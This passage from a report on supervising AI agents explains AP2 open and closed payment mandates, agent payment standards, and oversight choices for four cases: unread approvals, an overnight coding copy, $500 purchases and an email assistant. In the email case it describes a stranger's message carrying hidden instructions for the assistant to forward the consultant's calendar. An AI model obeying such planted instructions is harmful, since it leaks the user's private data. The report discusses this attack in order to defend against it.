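When the buyer will be absent, AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a different order:

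1. The buyer gives the agent a task, and the agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate that set the limits.
2. The buyer approves both on the trusted surface, which signs them. They name the agent's own digital key, so that no other agent can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows. The buyer can now leave.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the seller returns the signed statement.
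4. The agent writes closed mandates for that cart and signs them with its own key.
5. The agent presents the open and closed mandates together. The credential provider checks the purchase against the payment limits, and the seller checks it against the limits on what to buy. Payment then proceeds as before.

If the seller or credential provider can't tell whether the purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the exact purchase. The agent also must not reuse an open mandate unless the first attempt failed, which should stop it from making several purchases on one permission.

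Both routes end with closed mandates for one exact purchase, which the buyer approves in the first route and the agent signs in the second. AP2 therefore separates the routes by whether the buyer saw the final cart before paying, which is close to the attention view. It handles discretion through the limits in the open mandates. It covers reversibility least, because the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute but the specification doesn't cover how to resolve one.

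The signatures also don't show whether the buyer checked every item or approved without reading. Sellers can check only the limits that the buyer wrote down. If the charity's mandate allows up to $500 for printer paper, the seller can verify that the price is within that limit, but nothing in the mandate would show that another shop charged half as much.

Other payment standards are still in development. The FIDO Alliance is reviewing AP2 and a related framework from Mastercard. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework for card payments made by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorized. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief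 executive wrote that sellers still lacked a reliable way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

### Oversight for the four cases

The table applies the three questions to the four cases. Its last row separates published advice from inference.

| | Unread approvals | Overnight copy | Purchases up to $500 | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention latency | Too long, though the user is present | Until morning | Until evening | Until morning |
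| Discretion | Very little | Wide | Wide within the limit | Little, unless a message misleads it |
| Reversibility | Full | Full until the work leaves the copy | Partial, through returns | Almost none after sending |
| Oversight | Read all the changes once, at the end | Review and test in the morning | Read receipts daily and cap total spending | Hold replies until morning |
| Approval | None for the five files, but required for anything else | Required to move work into the real project | Required above $500 | Required for anything but a standard acceptance |
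| Responsibility | User for the edits requested, developer for any others | Programmer for what they accept, whoever set up the isolation for leaks | Charity for orders within the limit, supplier of the control if it fails | Consultant for the rule and for running it unattended, developer for weak defenses against hostile messages |
| Source of the advice | AWS on narrow standing permissions; the rest is inference | IMDA on sandboxes; the rest is inference | IMDA on approval above a set amount; the rest is inference | IMDA on approval before sending messages; the delay and the rest are inference |

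The programmer who approves prompts without reading them would probably treat additional prompts the same way. AWS accepts standing permissions for routine work if each covers a specific command or resource. A standing permission for the five files would replace dozens of unread approvals and reserve prompts for actions the programmer didn't expect. It would also make the log more accurate, because unread approvals make it look as if the programmer reviewed each action.

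IMDA advises against leaving OpenClaw, the agent from the student study, unsupervised for long. This advice seems to apply less to the overnight agent, which has access only to a copy, whereas OpenClaw often has access to its user's messages and files. IMDA also reports that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lets developers run coding agents in sandboxes with fewer approval requests. The risk comes in the morning, when the programmer wants to use eight hours of work and may be tempted to accept it unread. If they can't review it all, they could accept only the parts they can test.

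The $500 limit applies only to single orders, so the charity also needs a daily cap. A system outside the agent should enforce both limits. In another of IMDA's cases, the data company Terminal 3 declares a ceiling before each monthly payroll run, and secure hardware blocks any payment that exceeds it.

The email assistant may have more discretion in practice than it was given, because strangers write the messages it reads. A message might contain hidden instructions to forward the consultant's calendar. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation as a safeguard against such attacks, but the consultant can't confirm anything while asleep. It would be safer to give the assistant a tool that can only send a standard acceptance to whoever asked for the meeting.

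Holding the replies until 8 a.m. would help on two measures. The consultant would have time to read them and could still cancel any. After the night when the calendar failed to load, the consultant would have found 40 unsent acceptances instead of 40 meetings. Clients who write at 3 a.m. would have to wait until morning, as they would if the consultant answered personally.
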